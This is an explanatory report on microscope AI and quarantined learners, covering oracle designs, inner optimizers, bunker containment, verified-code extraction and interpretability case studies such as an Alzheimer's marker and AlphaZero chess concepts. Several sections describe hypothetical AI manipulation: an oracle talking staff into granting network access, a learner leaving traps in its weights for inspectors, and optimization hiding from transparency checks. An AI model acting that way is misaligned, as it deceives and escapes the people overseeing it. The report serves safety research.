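# Can a quarantined AI learner influence the world through the knowledge people extract from it?

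## What a quarantined learner is and how its knowledge gets out

A quarantined learner is a trained AI system that takes no actions, communicates with no one and has no internet connection. People extract what it has learned by running separate programs over its internal workings, then decide what to do with the results. The idea comes from AI safety research, where much of the worry is about systems that act, for example by copying themselves to another computer or talking an operator into a bad decision. A system that is only kept in storage can't do either.

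*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a well-known version called microscope AI. Its users train a model to predict some data, study the model's internals to learn about that data, and use what they learn to guide their decisions. This is stricter than oracle AI, an older proposal for a system that is only allowed to answer questions.

People extract knowledge from a quarantined learner in order to act on it, so the learner affects the world through them even though it is sealed off. A discovery that scientists extract from it can change which drugs a company tests and which patients a hospital screens. The learner might influence people only as any reference book does, or something about it might skew what they come to believe, whether or not it has an aim of its own.

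### Training a network to predict

In a hypothetical example, a research institute has blood samples that it froze decades ago and medical records showing which donors later developed a certain disease. It measures a few thousand substances in each sample and trains a model, on a computer with no outside connection, to predict the later diagnosis from these measurements. Nobody will ever use the model to diagnose a patient. The scientists want to know which substances its predictions depend on, because a substance that changes years before symptoms appear, called a candidate disease marker, could become the basis of a test.

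The model is a neural network, a program made of many small processing units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each connection between neurons has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. The first layer receives measurements, each later layer combines the numbers it receives, and the last layer outputs a probability of disease. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that in a model that processes images, the first layers might detect edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. The model learns these patterns during training, without anyone programming them in.

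Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. A common choice for each donor is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network assigned to the actual outcome, whether the donor fell ill or stayed well. If a donor fell ill, a predicted 90 percent chance of illness gives a loss of about 0.11 and a predicted 10 percent chance gives about 2.30, so confident mistakes produce large losses. Training aims to lower the average loss over all donors.

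It comes down through a very large number of small corrections. The review *Deep learning*, which Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2015, compares the weights to knobs, of which a typical system at the time might have had hundreds of millions. For each weight, the training program works out how much the error would rise or fall if that weight went up by a tiny amount. The full list of these numbers is the gradient. The program then moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

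new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient for that weight)

If the gradient for a weight is 0.5 and the step size is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.005. The program does this repeatedly over the whole collection of examples. This procedure, gradient descent, is most of what people call "learning" in a neural network.

The formula refers only to the recorded diagnoses, so a pattern that lowers the loss will tend to survive whether it has to do with the disease or with some accident of how the institute stored its samples. The people running the procedure don't pick the patterns. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on the inner mechanisms of networks, that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. This ignorance is also why the exercise might be useful.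 The researchers reason that if an AI outperforms human-designed tools in some scientific field, that suggests it represents something about the world that people do not yet know.

### What a representation is

A representation is the pattern of numbers inside a trained network that stands for something it has learned about its data. Some of these numbers are weights, which stay fixed after training. Others are activations, the values the neurons take when someone runs the network on a particular input. Studying a quarantined learner may therefore involve running it, so it isn't completely inert. To find out how it encodes kidney function, for example, the scientists may have to feed in a donor's measurements and record the activations.

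Researchers disagree about what it means for an internal state to "stand for" something. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, compared how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation, and found four properties that different researchers care about to different degrees. First, the state can carry information about something, meaning that it varies with that thing and the link is not spurious. Second, the information can be useful for a task. Third, the information can be in a usable format. Signals leaving the retina lack this property, because they contain the identity of the object in view but need further processing before a simple decoder can pick it out. Fourth, the system can actually use the state, so that it has a causal effect downstream.

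Much machine learning research tests only whether a state carries information. Baker and colleagues point out that this test alone cannot identify a misrepresentation. A person wearing prism glasses that flip the image will reach left for a cup that is on the right. But their visual states still depend on the positions of things as reliably as before, so measuring correlation would not reveal the error.

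The blood model has a related problem. A donor's age probably leaves traces in blood, and a program that looks for correlations may well find age in the activations even if the predictions don't depend on it. In 2023 Harding proposed stricter criteria for networks that process language, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses alongside its own. Harding's criteria require that the activations carry the information and that the system use it to perform its task.

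Extraction is faithful when it reports what the learner's computation relies on. A faithful report describes the learner accurately even if the learner is wrong about the world. If the blood model relies on a substance that has nothing to do with the disease, a faithful report will include that substance.

### Five steps from data to decision

The route from the institute's freezer to a hospital ward has five steps.

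1. Data. The institute chooses which donors to include and what to measure. Everything specific that the learner picks up about blood and disease comes from here.
2. Training. Gradient descent adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the recorded diagnoses. People decide when to stop, and which model to keep if they have trained several.
3. Stored representations. The finished network contains whatever patterns lowered the loss, in a form that no one can read directly.
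4. Extraction tool. A separate program turns those patterns into something legible, such as a ranked list of substances.
5. Human belief and action. The scientists conclude that a certain protein rises before the disease does. They publish, someone pays for a trial, and perhaps a hospital changes whom it screens.

Researchers have already done most of this with a real model. In January 2026 Goodfire, a company that builds tools for inspecting neural networks, published *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. The paper is about Pleiades, a model with 7 billion weights that the company Prima Mente trained on human DNA, including the loose fragments that circulate in blood. Prima Mente built an Alzheimer's classifier on top of Pleiades, using samples from 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with the disease.

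Goodfire found that the classifier relied mainly on the length of the DNA fragments. It had expected the main signal to be methylation, a chemical modification of DNA that earlier studies had tied to the disease. A much simpler classifier using fragment length alone scored 0.78 on 25 people from a separate group, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With so few people, the uncertainty is wide, from 0.56 to 0.95. Goodfire cautions that its method shows what drives the model's predictions, and that fragment length might track the disease or something else that happened to differ between the patients and the healthy volunteers.

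*FINGERS-7B* is another model like Pleiades, and combines genetic, metabolic and clinical data from a dementia prevention network. Its makers report patterns in gut microbes that predict cognitive decline three to five years before symptoms.

Neither project was an experiment in quarantine. A quarantine would add restrictions at the third step, by removing the learner's ability to act, converse and access a network. Losing conversation matters more than it may seem, because a system in a dialogue receives information about the person it is talking to and can adjust each reply to how that person reacted to the last one. The sealed blood model receives no such information. Its weights are the same whoever inspects them, and it cannot try again if a scientist finds the first result unconvincing.

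The rest of the path is open by design, because training the learner is pointless unless data can go in and knowledge can come out. Quarantine does not limit what people do with a finding, nor does it correct faults in the extraction tool, which may itself be a trained network. The path can also form a loop, in which one learner's findings change the data that a later learner trains on. If hospitals begin screening for a marker and treating people early, for example, the next decade's blood samples and diagnoses will look different.

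### Inner optimizers

A network could in principle contain something more active than a store of patterns, namely an optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent fits the definition because it searches through possible weights for ones with a low loss. A bottle cap is very good at keeping water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching.

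Training optimizes most image classifiers, but like the bottle cap, they don't optimize anything themselves. Training could also produce a network that predicts the results of various plans and selects the one whose result best meets its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this a mesa-optimizer. This report uses the plainer term "inner optimizer", including when only part of a network does the searching.

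An inner optimizer's goal may differ from the one it was trained on. Training checks only performance, so it would not rule out any goal that produced good performance during training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door happens to be red. It may have acquired the goal of reaching doors, or of reaching red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a blue door. They also compare this to evolution, which selected for the spread of genes but produced people who sometimes decide not to have children, though they offer this only as an analogy. Whether training a pure predictor would ever produce an inner optimizer is a separate, disputed question.

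### Three kinds of influence

A learner could affect people through its knowledge in three ways. The weakest is plain causal effect, where someone learns something and acts differently. All useful knowledge has this effect. The second is bias with no aim behind it, where the knowledge errs in a consistent direction and shifts decisions that way, but the error did not arise in order to shift them. The third is steering, where outputs or representations are as they are *because of* the effects they will have.

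A misprint in a medical textbook that turns a dose of 50 milligrams into 500 could have terrible consequences, but they would be causal effects that nobody intended. A less dangerous error has already spread through AI systems. The meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has appeared in a number of scientific papers. Retraction Watch (2025) reported a suggestion by Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraud in journals, that the phrase began with the faulty digitization of a two-column article from 1959. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, describe it as a "digital fossil" that AI systems have preserved and reinforced, and that is now nearly impossible to remove. The error passed from a page into training data and then into trained models without anyone having to want it to survive.

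A thermometer that reads two degrees high is biased. A nurse who relies on it will treat fevers that don't exist but rarely miss a real one, so the mistakes are in the same direction. The nurse can't discover the problem by taking the temperature a thousand times, only by comparing the thermometer with another one.

Whether a statement steers someone is separate from whether it is false. An adviser who wants a dam built might tell the minister about the jobs and electricity it would bring, but leave out the villages that the reservoir would flood. The adviser is steering the minister, even though a fact-checker would find nothing to correct.

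The adviser and the thermometer differ in how they would behave if their effects were different. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. If high readings led nurses to withhold medicine instead of giving it, the faulty thermometer would still read two degrees high. But the adviser would bring up different truths if talk of jobs put the minister off.

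The test is harder to apply to things people have made. A thermostat will not rewire itself if the heater starts cooling the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat and the process that created it can together count as an agent, even though the thermostat alone does not, and they say much the same of AI systems whose weights no longer change after training. Similarly, a manufacturer might set its thermometers two degrees high because it also sells fever medicine. Such a thermometer could be physically identical to the faulty one, but it would read high because high readings lead people to buy medicine.

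With a frozen learner, too, we have to look at how it was produced as well as what is inside it. If the institute trains twenty blood models and keeps the one whose markers bring in the most funding, the markers' effects help determine which markers the scientists see. This is at least a mild form of steering, and it doesn't require an inner optimizer.

Knowing what effects an answer would have is different from being shaped by those effects. A learner might represent the fact that news of a certain marker would set off a rush for testing as just one more fact about the world. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) base their proposal for a safe predictor on this difference between forecasting consequences and making predictions to bring them about. They call a predictor honest if no preference about the results of its answers affects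 those answers. Such a predictor can still be wrong because of poor data or too little computing power.

Suppose the extraction tool ranks one protein first. The protein may really rise before the disease. Or perhaps one hospital's freezer failed years ago, the protein builds up in thawed blood, and that hospital happened to treat the sickest donors. Or the protein may rank first because of what the scientists would do on finding it. The list looks the same in all three cases. Testing fresh blood from other hospitals would expose a false marker, whether it came from the broken freezer or from steering. It would not expose a learner in which some true markers were easy to find and others hard because of what people would do with them, since every marker on the list would pass.

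## From question-answering oracles to learners that are only inspected

Early proposals for confining a powerful AI still let it answer people's questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined this design, known as oracle AI. They saw no strong reason for AI to stop at human level, and a system far beyond that level would have great power to direct the future toward its own goals, which its makers might have got wrong. Researchers had found it harder than they expected to get the goals right, so restricting what the system could do looked like a possible alternative. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

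Suppose an oracle runs in a shielded room with no network, radio or robot arm, and the walls never fail. Occasionally someone types in a question and reads the reply on a screen. The reply has to leave the room because people built the oracle to get answers they could act on. An oracle with a goal of its own could therefore pursue it by influencing its readers. It could recommend a drug that can only be made with a machine it has designed, or persuade the staff that a rival laboratory is a month from disaster and that only an oracle with network access can prevent it. Better walls would not prevent this kind of social manipulation, because it works through the people who read the replies.

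Researchers have since proposed oracles that can only pick from a short list of replies, and others that are scored in training only on questions whose answers nobody reads. Microscope AI goes further and removes the reply entirely.

### Looking inside instead of asking

Hubinger wrote the main early account of microscope AI, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), after long conversations with Olah, who was leading an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. Olah replied in a comment that the summary was pretty accurate, but that the idea owed a lot to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen, and that Nick Cammarata had coined the term.

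Olah uses Google Translate to explain how a microscope differs from an oracle. Someone who pastes in a sentence and gets back a translation is using it as an oracle. But to translate well, the network must have learned a great deal about how languages work, and most of this never appears in any one translation. A microscope would be an interface that let a linguist examine that knowledge directly.

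In an earlier essay that Hubinger quotes, Olah compares visualizing a network's representations to looking through a telescope. The telescope puts the sky into a form we can see, and a scratch on the lens is easy to spot, especially for someone who has used a better telescope. A lens that makes everything look slightly too large is harder to notice, like the thermometer that always reads two degrees high.

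All of this depends on being able to read a large network in detail, and Olah was unusually optimistic about that. He imagined something like running a compiler in reverse, turning the network into code that people could understand, even if the code was as long as the core of the Linux operating system. Wei Dai, another commenter, asked what it would mean for such code to be "faithful" to the network. Gabriel Goh, who worked on Olah's team, suggested a working definition in which the code is faithful if it could replace the network with no loss of accuracy.

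But equal accuracy is a weaker standard than faithful extraction. Suppose a protein and a donor's age rise together in the institute's records. One program could predict the disease from the protein and another from age, and they would score about the same. Swapping one for the other wouldn't reduce accuracy, but it would lead the scientists to investigate the wrong factor. Goh added that the team had no interest in readable approximations of the network, so he evidently wanted more than matching scores.

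Olah also had a theory about how readability changes as models improve. Very simple models are easy to read. Somewhat better ones are harder, because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. Even better models have clearer concepts. His example was that the image classifier InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. He expected concepts to keep getting clearer until roughly human-level performance, after which they would stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

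If that is right, it is a problem for microscope AI, which is most valuable where the learner knows something that people don't. Olah expected the concepts to become hard to follow in those cases, but he hoped that people could still understand them with effort.

Daniel Filan, who reviewed the article about a year later, doubted the evidence for the theory. He wrote that image classifiers seem to use concepts close to ours, but that it is hard to reason about those concepts with confidence without knowing how the network builds them. He suggested Go as a test. Players had by then had strong open-source programs for a couple of years, and had learned a lot from the programs' moves and their estimates of who was winning. But as far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go from looking *inside* the programs. It wasn't even clear whether the programs had learned the mathematical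 theory of the late endgame, the one part of Go that mathematicians have worked out satisfactorily.

That complaint was fair in 2020, though Filan couldn't tell whether people had failed or had hardly tried. Goodfire's finding about DNA fragment length is still tentative, but it is the kind of result that was missing then, because researchers found it by looking inside a model and it surprised them.

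### The 2019 debate

The comments under Hubinger's article contain most of the arguments that people still have about whether a microscope would be safe. A commenter called Gurkenglas argued that an oracle needs some incentive to give useful answers, whereas a microscope only has to be shown a situation and build an internal model of it, which people then read. Gurkenglas thought this would be useful even if the system's goals were bad, because an accurate picture of the world helps with almost any goal.

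Gurkenglas also argued that the learner could not tailor an attack to humans, because people would read a great deal out of it while telling it almost nothing. In the extreme version, researchers would find the simplest abstract game that requires general intelligence, perhaps something like Nomic, in which changing the rules is a move. They would train an AI only on that game, then study the inner optimizers it produced to learn about AI design. The program that summarized the results would view the learner from a randomly chosen perspective, so that nothing inside the learner could be arranged to suit that perspective. Gurkenglas admitted that such an AI might still work out that someone was studying it, and might even guess our laws of physics.

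Ofer, another commenter, replied that a microscope has incentives too, because training it to predict the next word in a text, for example, amounts to rewarding it for good answers to the question "what is the next word?" It is a microscope only because of how people use it after training. If the training procedure can produce something dangerous, it will have done so before anyone tries to extract knowledge from it. Ofer concluded that people should build microscopes only with training procedures that are themselves safe.

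Ofer is right that locking a model away doesn't change how it was trained. Gradient descent would produce the same blood model whether the institute planned to seal it or sell it to hospitals. But the kind of training also matters, which partly answers Ofer's point. Olah thought that agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and is rewarded according to the results, raise a much wider range of accident concerns than models trained to predict.

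For Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, the important feature of a microscope was instead that it does not model what will happen as a result of its outputs, which would rule out manipulation and deceit. An agent has to model the results of its outputs, because a robot can't vacuum a floor without modeling what its motors will do. An oracle might or might not do so. Byrnes pointed out that when Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, discusses oracles, he means systems that deliberately choose their output to make the user's beliefs more accurate. Such an oracle steers the user, even if for a good purpose, so its safety depends on whether its purpose is the one its builders intended.

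Byrnes proposed keeping the interface out of training. Training would produce only a model of the world, and people would then write the program that reads it, so nothing in training would have shaped the outputs people see. Interpretability tools seemed to him about as good an interface as any, but he hoped they would recover causal relationships as well as individual concepts, and perhaps even search those relationships for a way to bring about a desired result. A tool that did such a search would itself be an optimizer, but people would have written it and chosen its goal.

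Byrnes was less enthusiastic about telling the learner nothing about the world. A system that has seen only an abstract game may be safer, but it won't know what causes Alzheimer's. It might also learn a lot about the world by observing its own algorithm. The institute can follow Gurkenglas's advice only to a limited extent, because a model needs data about human blood to find markers in it.

### The bunker

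Byrnes's *Self-supervised learning and manipulative predictions* (2019) raises a concern about predictors whose outputs or internal states affect the data they receive later. Engineers might set up this feedback on purpose. It could also happen by accident, if someone reads a system's internal logs and restarts it with different data because of what the logs contain, or if activity in its memory chips gives off radio signals that somehow change its inputs.

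One of his solutions was to lock the learner in an underground bunker and run it under homomorphic encryption until training is finished. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process scrambled data without unscrambling it, so anyone watching the machine would see only noise. The training data would be fixed in advance. In the comments on Hubinger's article, Byrnes half-jokingly described how the operators would then cut the power, dig the computer out and inspect its model of the world.

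This removes every live interaction, so during training nobody sees what the learner computes and nobody's reaction can reach it. But people still dig up the hard drive afterward, and Byrnes thought that an ambitious system with bad goals could leave traps on it for whoever reads it.

For such a trap to work, some part of the network would need a goal about the world outside the bunker. It would also have to guess that someone would read the weights, and roughly how. And it would have to get the trap into the weights, even though gradient descent sets them and tends to undo anything that makes the predictions worse.

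The guess about readers is the easiest of these to imagine, at least for a learner trained on much of the internet. Byrnes argued that a system with broad knowledge of the world and some information about its own processing could infer that it is an AI, and then infer how people commonly use AIs. It would not need any experience of being read. The blood model has seen only measurements and diagnoses, so it has little to reason from.

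How a learner would get a trap into the weights is much harder to picture, and nobody in the 2019 exchange explained it. The answer depends on whether training on fixed data can give a predictor goals at all. Byrnes took up that question again in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, and Bengio's proposal for a goalless "Scientist AI" also depends on it.

Byrnes suggested that looking for traps might be easier than guarding against every possible interaction. That seems reasonable, because the inspectors can take as long as they like, make copies and try different tools, while a trap has to work on readers the learner has never observed. But in his original plan, the operators would then take the learner out of the bunker and build it into a system that answers questions, which would bring back some of the interactions that the bunker had removed.

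Computing inside the bunker is also far slower than ordinary computing because it is done under homomorphic encryption, and the operators can't look at a half-trained model to see whether something has gone wrong. For the blood model, an ordinary computer with its network cable removed would give most of the bunker's benefit.

### Checking that nothing inside is optimizing

If no part of the learner is pursuing a goal, it has no reason to set traps. In Hubinger's 2020 version of microscope AI, developers therefore use transparency tools, which reveal a network's inner workings, to verify during training that the predictor isn't performing any optimization.

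Under Hubinger's check, any sign of optimization is a reason to stop, so nobody has to judge an inner optimizer's goal. Most safety proposals that allow for an inner optimizer have to show that its goal is good.

Hubinger doubted whether the rule makes sense even in principle, because a good predictor may need to optimize. If the institute added records of which treatment each patient's doctor chose, a network might predict a skilled doctor's choices in unfamiliar cases by comparing the possible treatments and picking the best one by the doctor's standards. That would make it an optimizer, even though it would be using the doctor's objective only to predict what the doctor would do. Hubinger thought it quite likely that any model that can identify someone's best action has to run some optimization to find it.

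Developers would then have to rule out such questions, get the answers without optimizing, or show that this kind of optimization is harmless. Ruling them out would be safest but would make the system much less useful, since people often want to know the best course of action. The original blood model avoids most of this problem because it predicts an illness instead of a decision.

He also doubted whether the tools would be good enough in practice. A model might begin to optimize, and perhaps to deceive, before the tools could detect it, so a later check that found nothing would be weak evidence of safety. The scientists use the same kind of tool to read what the model has learned, so a weakness that made the check miss an optimizer could also distort what they read.

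### Keeping people out of the data

Hubinger's overview includes a related design called STEM AI (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Developers train a model only on abstract problems in these fields and use transparency tools to make sure it isn't reasoning about anything else. The model may give answers, so it need not be quarantined, but the same data restriction would work for a quarantined learner. This restriction is milder than the one Gurkenglas suggested, because the learner still learns about the physical world, though not about people.

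The aim is to make manipulation harder. To mislead a scientist, a system needs some idea of what the scientist will believe, and a system that has never modeled people is unlikely to develop one. Hubinger adds that modeling agents such as humans may make a system more likely to become an agent itself, so avoiding such models might also make inner optimizers less likely.

It doesn't rule them out. Hubinger notes that a model that thinks only about its permitted subjects could still create models that think about other subjects. He also expects that, in the limit of very capable systems, even STEM AIs will develop intermediate goals that put them at odds with people, unless the checks prevent it.

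Keeping information about people out of the data is also harder with real scientific data than with abstract problems. The institute's blood records partly reflect human behavior, because a diagnosis exists only if someone went to a doctor and the doctor ordered a test. Donors who worry about their health may have earlier diagnoses than donors who don't. A network could pick up traces of these habits without seeing a sentence about human behavior, though this would not enable it to flatter anyone.

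How much usefulness is lost depends on the field. Hubinger thought that solving problems such as protein folding could bring enormous economic benefits and help cure major illnesses, which would be enough for some purposes. The same system would be no use for economics, politics or most clinical medicine. It also couldn't help make other AI systems share human aims, because its safety comes from never thinking about humans. Hubinger feared that STEM AI might make things worse by producing technology that makes powerful AI easier to build but no safer.

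### Turning learned knowledge into verified code

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) still keep the learner sealed, but they extract its knowledge as ordinary software rather than as a finding that scientists read. The software comes with a mathematical proof that it does what it should.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that neural networks are powerful because they learn well. Small changes in the weights produce small changes in the error, so gradient descent can find a good solution, while a search through all possible computer programs would be hopeless. Once the network has found a good algorithm, people no longer need the network. They could rewrite the algorithm as conventional code and run that instead, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect little or no loss of performance.

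The work has four parts: discovering the algorithm or knowledge, specifying what the final program must do, writing the program, and proving that it meets the specification. AI already does the first part well, and the two authors want people to stay in charge of the specification, with help from AI. They hope to automate the rest. A language model could write the program directly, or a second AI could study the network of the AI that made the discovery and translate what it finds into a program.

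Trust in the program depends on the proof, which can be very hard to find but is quick and mechanical to check. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for MetaMath, a system of formal mathematics, that takes only 300 lines of Python. An AI may write the program and the proof, but never the checker. If the proof passes, the program meets its specification, regardless of who wrote it or why. Few other safeguards work equally well for honest and malicious sources.

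In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small example from his work with Ziming Liu. A network learns to add numbers, and a program then distills what it has learned into verifiable code that works through the digits much as a schoolchild does. Addition suits this method well because we can define correct addition exactly.

We can't do that for a disease marker. Someone could prove that a program ranks proteins by how well they predicted the disease in the institute's records. But no proof could show that the top protein rises before the disease in people the institute never tested, because that is a fact about the world. If a freezer failure had spoiled some of the samples, the program would pass every check and still put the wrong protein first. Verifying code guarantees what software does, so it works much better for extracting an algorithm than a discovery about nature.

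Software that acts in the world has a related specification problem. The LessWrong post *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification* asks how anyone could formally specify that a system must not kill humans when it is unclear how a specification could refer to a human. The post also objects that the algorithms people can extract are very simple compared with what models can do. The plan's need for automated proofs is now less of an obstacle. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro admitted that AI could not yet verify code on its own at the level they needed, but AI has since become far better at formal proof.

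They also concede that turning all of one's knowledge into code may require at least human-level general intelligence, so a safety method that relies on this might arrive too late. Tegmark has since conjectured that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with its intelligence. Cats can't write down anything they know, people can write down a modest part, and a very intelligent AI might export most of what it knows.

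This addresses a different question from Olah's theory, though it sounds like the opposite. Olah was asking whether people could understand a very capable network, and Tegmark is asking whether the network could explain itself in code. For mathematics and software, letting the AI do the explaining is safe within the limits of the specification, because the checker catches both mistakes and tricks. For a claim about blood, it would mean trusting the learner's account of what it knows, which quarantine was supposed to avoid.

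The finished code may also act directly, for instance by controlling a drone or a DNA synthesizer. It can then affect the world without anyone having to read and believe anything, and the safety of the whole arrangement depends on the specification.

### Competing with agents

Hubinger's article lists four ways in which interpretability might make AI safer, in Olah's order of importance, and microscopes come last. Olah did not expect microscopes to prevail, and he mostly agreed with the writer Gwern's argument that systems which act will outcompete systems which only inform. He still hoped that researchers might change course, or that a group with a large lead over its rivals could keep using microscopes for quite some time.

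Hubinger called performance perhaps the biggest uncertainty about the design. Training a strong predictor was clearly practical, but nobody knew how much work it would take to extract its knowledge. A microscope AI can't control a robot's hand, and it is impractical for small decisions so numerous that hiring a person to make each one would be too expensive. Hubinger thought it might do well where a few people make a small number of important decisions, such as in running a company or planning research. Those people can study what the learner knows before deciding, and customers or partners may even prefer to deal with a human.

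As Olah expected, the leading models now act as agents. They write and run code, use other software and work through long tasks with little supervision. Reinforcement learning, which Olah considered riskier than prediction, is now a normal part of building the most capable systems. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

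Some of the precautions around that training do look like quarantine. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported this change in October, after a series of incidents. The following month, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its frontier models now train without live internet access, that monitoring automatically stops a job if the model reaches the internet anyway, and that it can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

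These measures contain an agent only temporarily. During training, the model still acts in a sandboxed environment, and the results of its actions shape its weights. If it passes review, OpenAI's staff and later the public start using it, and it talks to people and acts on their behalf. A microscope would never leave containment, and its training would not reward it for the results of any action.

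An order to halt also does little about knowledge that has already been released. OpenAI can stop a model from producing more output, but the institute can't recall a false marker in 35 seconds once other laboratories have started building on it.

This competition matters little to the institute. It never wanted the blood model to act, so it loses nothing by forbidding that. A drug company, by contrast, could ask an agent to read the literature, analyze its data and propose the next experiment, and get an answer the same day. It would choose a sealed learner only if it believed that inspecting the learner's network would yield discoveries the agent would miss, or that the agent's advice was too risky to follow.

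## How knowledge is extracted and what has been found this way

The case for preferring a sealed learner to an agent depends partly on how much knowledge people can extract by inspecting the learner. Most of the tools for this are new. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces a wave of work with simple probes to 2016–2019 and reports that researchers were using sparse autoencoders on models with billions of weights by mid-2024. Language models that describe another network's activations in words are newer still.

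The tools differ in how much analysts have to know beforehand. Some can only test for things the analysts have already named, while others produce unnamed candidates that somebody then has to interpret.

### Probes

A probe is a small model that predicts some property from a network's activations. Suppose the scientists want to know whether the blood model encodes kidney function. They run it on a few thousand donors whose kidney function they have measured, and record the activations at one layer. Then they train the probe on most of these donors. In the simplest version it is a weighted sum:

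predicted kidney function = w · z + b

Here z is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that the probe learns, and b is a constant. The scientists then test the probe on the remaining donors. If it predicts well, that layer contains information about kidney function that a simple formula can extract, though the network may not use that information.

Because the analysts supply the labels, a probe can't find anything they haven't thought of. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the game by playing against itself. It found many strong matches, even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game. The result was striking, but chess players could learn little from it because they already knew all the concepts being tested.

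Probes can also show where human concepts stop describing a network well. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. Probes detected concepts such as control of the center with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in deeper layers. That fits Olah's expectation that the concepts of very capable networks become alien. Alternatively, the deeper layers may still contain the human concepts in a form too complicated for the probes to detect.

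### Sparse autoencoders and the Alzheimer's marker

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Researchers use it because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes individual neurons hard to interpret.

The autoencoder first turns the activations z into a list of feature strengths f, most of them zero. It then tries to rebuild the activations from those strengths. If the rebuilt version is ẑ, training minimizes

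loss = ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₙ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using features. The analysts choose λ, which sets the balance between the two. Suppose λ is 0.05. A description with three features of strength 1 and a squared error of 0.6 has a loss of 0.75. One with thirty such features and a squared error of 0.1 has a loss of 1.6, so training favors the shorter, less accurate description.

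The output is a dictionary of features without names. To name a feature, a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate it most strongly. People also use attribution to find which features affect the prediction they care about. The gradient method used in training can estimate how much the model's output would change if a given feature were a little stronger.

Goodfire used both probes and an autoencoder on Pleiades, the DNA model behind the Alzheimer's classifier. The probes could read methylation and fragment length accurately from the last layer, but were less successful with a fragment's place in the genome. These results gave no reason to think the classifier relied on length rather than methylation. Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder that keeps only the strongest features instead of applying a penalty, and traced the disease predictions back through it. Nine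 features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length.

Goodfire then distilled the large model, which means replacing it with a much simpler one that people can read. It computed seven statistics about fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements. It resampled the training data 100 times and kept the 11 measurements that proved useful in at least 90 of the samples. The final classifier is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up the weighted measurements and converts the total to a probability.

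This formula scored 0.78 on the 25 people from the separate group. Goodfire ran the same procedure on methylation and on estimates of which cell types the DNA came from, and the resulting formulas scored 0.55 and 0.54, barely better than chance. Combining all three kinds of measurement raised the score to 0.84. The classifier scored 0.51 at detecting Parkinson's disease, which is about chance, so it probably isn't just detecting signs of brain degeneration in general.

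But a sample of 25 people is too small to show whether length is a better marker than methylation. The plausible range for methylation, 0.29 to 0.79, overlaps a lot with the range for length. Goodfire also reports scores for six formulas on the same 25 people, which makes the best formula look somewhat better than it would on a new group.

The learner, Pleiades, made a fairly small contribution. It provided the hint that fragment length was worth examining and some of the cutoffs between short and long fragments. Prima Mente had picked regions of the genome where methylation differs between cell types relevant to the disease. Goodfire's analysts chose the seven statistics, drawing partly on cancer research, where fragment length is already an active subject. They appear to have fitted the formula to the patients' diagnoses rather than copying any of it from Pleiades's weights.

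The hint was still useful because nobody had systematically studied fragment length in Alzheimer's, though scientists could have done so without any AI. Goodfire describes its method as a way to decide which hypotheses to test first. A tool that moved one neglected protein to the top of a list of thousands could save the institute years, even if every later step were ordinary laboratory work.

### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

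The most ambitious attempt to extract new knowledge from a network also involved chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

Schut and colleagues represented each concept as a vector v, a list of numbers with one entry for each activation in a layer. Multiplying v entry by entry with z, the list of the layer's activations for a position, and adding up the results gives v · z, which measures how strongly the concept is present in that position. Finding a concept's vector is easy if people have labeled some positions as examples of it. Schut and colleagues had no such labels, so they used AlphaZero's preferences instead.

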